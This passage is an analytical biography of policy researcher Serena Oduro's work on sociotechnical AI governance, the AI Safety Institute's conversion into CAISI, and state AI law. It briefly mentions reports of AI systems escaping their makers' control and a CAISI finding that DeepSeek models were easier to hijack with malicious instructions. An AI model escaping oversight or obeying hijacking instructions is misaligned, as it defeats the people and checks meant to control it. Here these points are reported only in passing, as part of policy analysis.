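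Third, Oduro and Kneese want the public to take part in designing AI systems and in deciding whether to use them at all. They define participation to include "decision-making power", but several of the methods they propose, such as surveys and focus groups, offer much less. A housing authority can hold a focus group with tenants and then buy the screening program regardless of what they say. A month later, Kneese told Robertson that meetings on public involvement in AI tend to consist of academics, tech company researchers and people like herself, with few workers or union representatives. Hiring more social scientists would not by itself solve this, since they could end up speaking for the people who are missing.

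Oduro and Kneese point out that technology companies have employed social scientists for decades. Xerox's research center brought them into product development in the late 1970s, and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell started Intel's first user experience group in 2005. Companies still tend to place them in ethics or sustainability teams, away from the main product. This history is a better argument for hiring social scientists in business than in government. A company hires ethnographers to learn what customers will use, whereas a regulator needs findings that hold up when a company disputes them.

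The brief also overstates its evidence. It says early research shows that sociotechnical methods significantly improve outcomes for users, developers and affected communities. For this it cites a theoretical chapter and two books, one on racism in search engines and one on the surveillance of truck drivers. These are good sources on how technology goes wrong, but they don't compare projects that used such methods with projects that didn't.

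The brief seems to have attracted some press attention. Oduro's staff page lists Politico among the outlets where her work has appeared, and a Politico article called "AI Needs the Non-Quants, Too" matches the brief's subject. She probably didn't write the article, because Data & Society's home page labels it "press" but labels a nearby article in The Hill an "op-ed".

### Hiring, purchasing and standards

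Oduro and Kneese make three recommendations, mainly to the federal government. The first is to hire social scientists and humanities scholars through the National AI Talent Surge (a recruitment drive under Biden's executive order) and under a March 2024 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget. They say some posts should be open to people without technical training.

The existing rules favored technical candidates. In early 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the government had approved faster hiring for four kinds of AI job: computer engineers, computer scientists, IT specialists, and management and program analysts. Only the last was open to an obviously nontechnical candidate. But the hiring drive also sought sociologists and economists to "quantify and analyze" AI's effects on society, according to a federal progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*.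 Oduro and Kneese were asking for a broader range of experts, including experts in public participation.

The budget office memo created a clear role for people with social science expertise. It required agencies to document the expected benefit of certain AI systems, using qualitative evidence where they couldn't measure the benefit, and to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

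The second recommendation is that agencies require companies to show they have studied a product's social effects before selling it to the government. This would go further than AB 13. The third is to include social science and the humanities in all guidelines and standards for assessing AI, including those of the Safety Institute. At the workshop, Oduro had similarly asked for social questions to be part of all the technical work.

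The brief leaves out much of the practical detail, such as how many social scientists an agency needs or what a company must do to pass its review. The Center for Democracy & Technology helped fill this gap by publishing coordinated advice for AI practitioners on using social science expertise.

### The need for engineers

A month after the brief, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) made what looks like the opposite case. It compared policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China with the available technology, and found that governments were relying on tools that didn't exist. For example, the US and EU both wanted developers to report large training runs, but nobody had a method for verifying whether a company was training a large model. Governments also lacked the staff to solve such problems. According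 to 2017 figures, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the US went into government, while more than 65 percent joined companies.

Reuel and colleagues also use a transport disaster as an example, but draw a different lesson than Oduro and Kneese do. Engineers at the US aviation regulator didn't fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes and classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. More interviews with passengers would not have given the engineers the technical understanding they lacked.

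The two positions are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Oduro and Kneese want social science alongside technical work, and say their brief "is not meant to devalue technical interventions". Reuel and colleagues reject purely technical fixes and say governance also needs social science and public engagement. They include better ways to evaluate AI's effects on society in their list of technical problems to solve.

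The disagreement comes up again when an agency can fill only one post. The choice should depend on what the agency has to find out. Checking a company's claims about its training run takes an engineer, while learning whether home care clients have stopped leaving the house takes someone who knows how to interview them. The brief would be more useful to a hiring manager if it sorted tasks this way.

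### What counts as "sociotechnical"

The recommendations on purchasing and standards also depend on agreement about what "sociotechnical" means. Chen and Metcalf acknowledged that policymakers and companies used the word inconsistently, and that some technologists used it to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's job. They insisted that it describes a method of observation and is not a synonym for "ethical" or "good".

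Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, found that the confusion extends to academic research. Their search found 1,525 articles, which they were still screening when they reported their first findings. Some authors use "sociotechnical" mainly to make a technical product look responsible, often by adding a checklist at the end. Others try to change how developers build and test systems, for instance by involving users in the design. A third group uses the word to criticize the economic and political interests behind AI. These categories are preliminary, and the researchers don't say how many articles fall into each. The paper's co-authors include Dobbe, a researcher sympathetic to the sociotechnical approach, whose work on vehicle crashes Oduro and Kneese had cited.

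The purchasing rule has a serious problem. A company selling software for benefit claims could satisfy its wording by interviewing a few users and calling this a sociotechnical evaluation. An agency could prevent that by asking for specific evidence, such as how many claimants the company consulted, what problems they reported and what the company changed as a result. Someone at the agency would still have to judge the answers, which is a good reason for the first recommendation.

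That recommendation lost its political support on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the basis for the hiring drive. Agencies then dismissed many employees who were still on probation, which put recent hires especially at risk. In April the budget office replaced the March 2024 memo. The new memo still requires agencies to assess AI systems in high-impact uses, including their effects on civil rights, but it drops the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Agencies can still hire sociologists for these assessments, but the White House encourages it much less.

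## Policy manager: federal retreat, state policy and the limits of research translation, from 2025

Data & Society's staff page still listed Oduro as a senior policy analyst in March 2025, and the byline of an article she published on June 16 gives her title as policy manager. She was probably promoted that spring, or a little earlier if the staff page was out of date.

When her title changed, she moved from working with the US AI Safety Institute to working on state policy, according to Data & Society. By June the institute had been renamed and had lost part of its purpose, but it is unclear from her biographies whether this is why her job changed.

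### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. New York City would very likely have had to stop enforcing its requirement for bias audits of hiring software, which Oduro had written about in 2022.

Oduro and Chen wrote a brief opposing a ban on state AI regulation. Congress had no comparable law ready to replace the ones the ban would have blocked. The argument for the ban was that a company selling the same program in fifty states could face fifty definitions of discrimination. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump instead issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those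 laws, but it gave legislators a reason to expect a lawsuit.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its summary of the announcement, the department described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" and said AI could strengthen the economy and national security. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

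CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center would keep evaluating AI systems' capabilities and risks, developing best practices and linking government with industry. The department wanted the center to concentrate on risks the department considered demonstrable, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses.

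Oduro responded thirteen days later in Tech Policy Press with an article sarcastically titled "Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable: Tech Innovators". She argues that the tech industry was the one group doing well under an administration that had made life harder for immigrants, researchers and federal workers.

Her first objection is that the center would put industry first. The Safety Institute's mission had included working with academics and civil society, while Commerce called CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in government. She concedes that the old arrangement was never comfortable, because Commerce exists to promote business and was always likely to favor companies. Getting NIST to take in what academics and civil society wanted had been "an uphill battle" even when Biden's executive order required it.

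The second objection is about discrimination. Oduro traces how the label for good AI changed over a decade, from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and then "secure", and thinks CAISI dropped values altogether in favor of innovation. She points to the United Kingdom, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025 and said it would not focus on bias. In her view, governments were coming to study only harms that threaten the state. Some harms to individuals, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, would still get attention, but discrimination would not, even though researchers had documented it well.

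She also doubted that international cooperation would last. The Safety Institute had helped launch a network of similar bodies in San Francisco in November 2024. Three months later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said the administration was interested in AI's opportunities and rejected "hand-wringing about safety". Commerce then assigned CAISI to protect American companies from foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards. Oduro concluded that the center's aim was "capture" instead of collaboration, though she acknowledged that the Safety Institute had also served American power.

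Her contrast between protecting the state and protecting people is too sharp. A cyberattack on a hospital threatens both national security and the patients whose operations it delays. The argument about research priorities is stronger, since a small center that works on weapons and foreign models has little staff time left to study whether software treats Black applicants fairly.

Other observers also thought the new name mattered. Carvao (2025), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more favorable. He welcomed the plan to test both domestic and foreign models and said innovation and security belonged together, but warned that Congress had to give the center enough money and authority to do the job.

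### The center's record since 2025

Events soon supported Oduro on discrimination. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, along with references to misinformation and climate change. The Society and Technology group proposed in 2023 was supposed to put that framework into practice.

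The plan also called for CAISI to check Chinese models for government propaganda. In September the center published an evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American models, were easier to hijack with malicious instructions, and more often repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. It is reasonable to measure political slant in a rival country's products, but Oduro had in mind a different kind of bias, such as that of a tenant-screening program that turns away qualified Black applicants.

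Her claim that the government's interest in working with other countries was "over" was overstated. The United States stayed in the international network, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name dropped the word "safety", as CAISI's had, but the members kept working on how to test AI.

The center then had problems that the essay did not predict. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress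 began asking why.

By October its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and agencies have widely adopted it. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the term to diplomats' emails, speeches and job titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records. The term adds another label to Oduro's list, one that describes how powerful the technology is supposed to be but not how anyone should use it.

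Control over the center has shifted toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

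Critics of this arrangement fear that politics could influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Its defenders think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could be right, but while the reports stay unpublished, outsiders can't check whether anyone has softened them. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released that by September either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

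Testing has continued elsewhere in NIST. In July 2026, NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. These grades can help a buyer choose a model, but they provide little information about what happens to people when an agency or employer uses it.

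Oduro forecast that industry and national security would dominate American AI policy for the next four years. She looks right about industry so far. After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Her forecast about national security is less clearly right, because a government that put national security first would presumably have given its testing center a permanent director and a larger budget. Even OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Oduro had pictured a center that would serve American power effectively, but Carson's warning about resources has proved more accurate.

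### "Troubling translation"

The Safety Institute had also tested Oduro's way of working. An earlier version of her staff page credited her with "cross-sectoral translational work", which meant helping researchers, companies, advocates and officials use one another's knowledge. In November 2025 she published an article questioning how much such translation can achieve.

In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) object to the common advice that researchers should simply "translate" their findings for policymakers. The advice assumes that research fails to influence policy because officials can't understand it or don't have time to read it, and that a shorter, clearer version would fix this. Oduro and her co-authors argue that this overlooks how complicated policymaking is. They use two case studies to argue that sociotechnical research becomes part of AI governance through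 meaningful relationships as well as translation.

Mateescu's research on home care apps can illustrate the difference. A translator might use her interviews in a two-page brief to ask a state to stop penalizing visits outside the home. The official who receives it may have just signed a long contract with the app's vendor, and may answer to legislators who worry mainly about fraud. A researcher who had been talking to that official for a year would know about both obstacles. She might suggest a settings change that the contract already allows, or collect evidence on whether flagging trips to the park catches any fraud.

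The four authors had experienced this exchange in different roles. Alice E. Marwick, who studies social media and disinformation, directs research at Data & Society. Charley Johnson used to lead its Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, where scholars and government leaders learn from one another, according to Internet Policy Review's *Charley Johnson*. Erie Meyer, of Georgetown University's technology law institute, had been chief technologist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so she had been the kind of official researchers hope to reach.

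The article appeared in a special issue of the peer-reviewed journal Internet Policy Review. Molnar, Harkin and Hengartner (2025), in *Introduction to the special issue*, say the aim was to examine how researchers from different fields collaborate, a subject most papers leave in the background. Two cases can be enough for that purpose, because a researcher can follow a piece of research through meetings and drafts and find the point where knowing someone made a difference. A survey of hundreds of officials would probably miss it.

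Two cases can't show how often relationships work, or whether a good brief from a stranger would have worked just as well. That would require comparing similar projects with and without such ties, including projects that failed. Another problem is that participants pick the cases. They know about conversations that no outsider heard, but they are judging their own work, and an institute that invests in contacts with government has an interest in finding that contacts matter.

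Other researchers have kept the idea of translation and tried to develop it. In *Translating research for policy*, Connelly, Vanderhoven and colleagues say there is already broad agreement about why academic research often fails to be useful to government. To explain the barriers better, they take the word "translation" literally and borrow ideas from the study of literary and other translation, including the translator's loyalty. A translator who owes loyalty to both the author and the reader already has a relationship with each of them, so translation and relationship-building are closer than the title "Troubling translation" implies. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) supports Oduro and her co-authors more directly. It urges behavioral scientists to build long-term trust with policymakers, ideally over several projects, but does not test whether this works.

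There is still a case for putting policy recommendations in writing. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (2026), a study of research on AI in education, starts from the assumption that explicit policy recommendations help evidence reach decision-makers, so it doesn't refute Oduro and her co-authors. But a friendly official still needs a document to show a minister or a committee, and a public document, unlike a private conversation, lets opponents see the argument and answer it.

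Relationships also favor organizations that can afford to maintain them. Large technology companies can send people to every agency and statehouse, and Oduro's complaint about CAISI was that industry had become its main contact. If access determines which evidence counts, civil society groups need rules that guarantee them a hearing, because good personal contacts are a poor substitute. Oduro had supported one such rule, a duty to consult, in the federal bill and in her comment to the NTIA.

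Relationships with policymakers are also easily lost. Ed Chau, who carried AB 13 in California, left the Assembly in December 2021 to become a judge. The Safety Institute's leadership, mission and name all changed after one election. Hiring social scientists into government, as Oduro and Kneese had proposed, could make access to their knowledge less dependent on outside contacts, but the dismissals of 2025 showed that staff posts can disappear too. Working with many states spreads the risk, since a change of governor in one doesn't affect the others, but it requires building many more relationships.

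### The poetry collection

Oduro is also writing a collection of poems that takes a Black feminist approach to AI, the theme of her 2021 guide. Ragdale, an artists' residency in Lake Forest, Illinois, awarded her a HUMAN Residency fellowship to work on it. Her biographies give no title, publisher or publication date for the book.

According to Data & Society, she has presented her policy work and her independent work on Black feminism at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the University of California, Berkeley, the Africa Law Tech Festival and FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. She has also spoken at a summit run by Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and featured her in its "AI-conic Minds" series.
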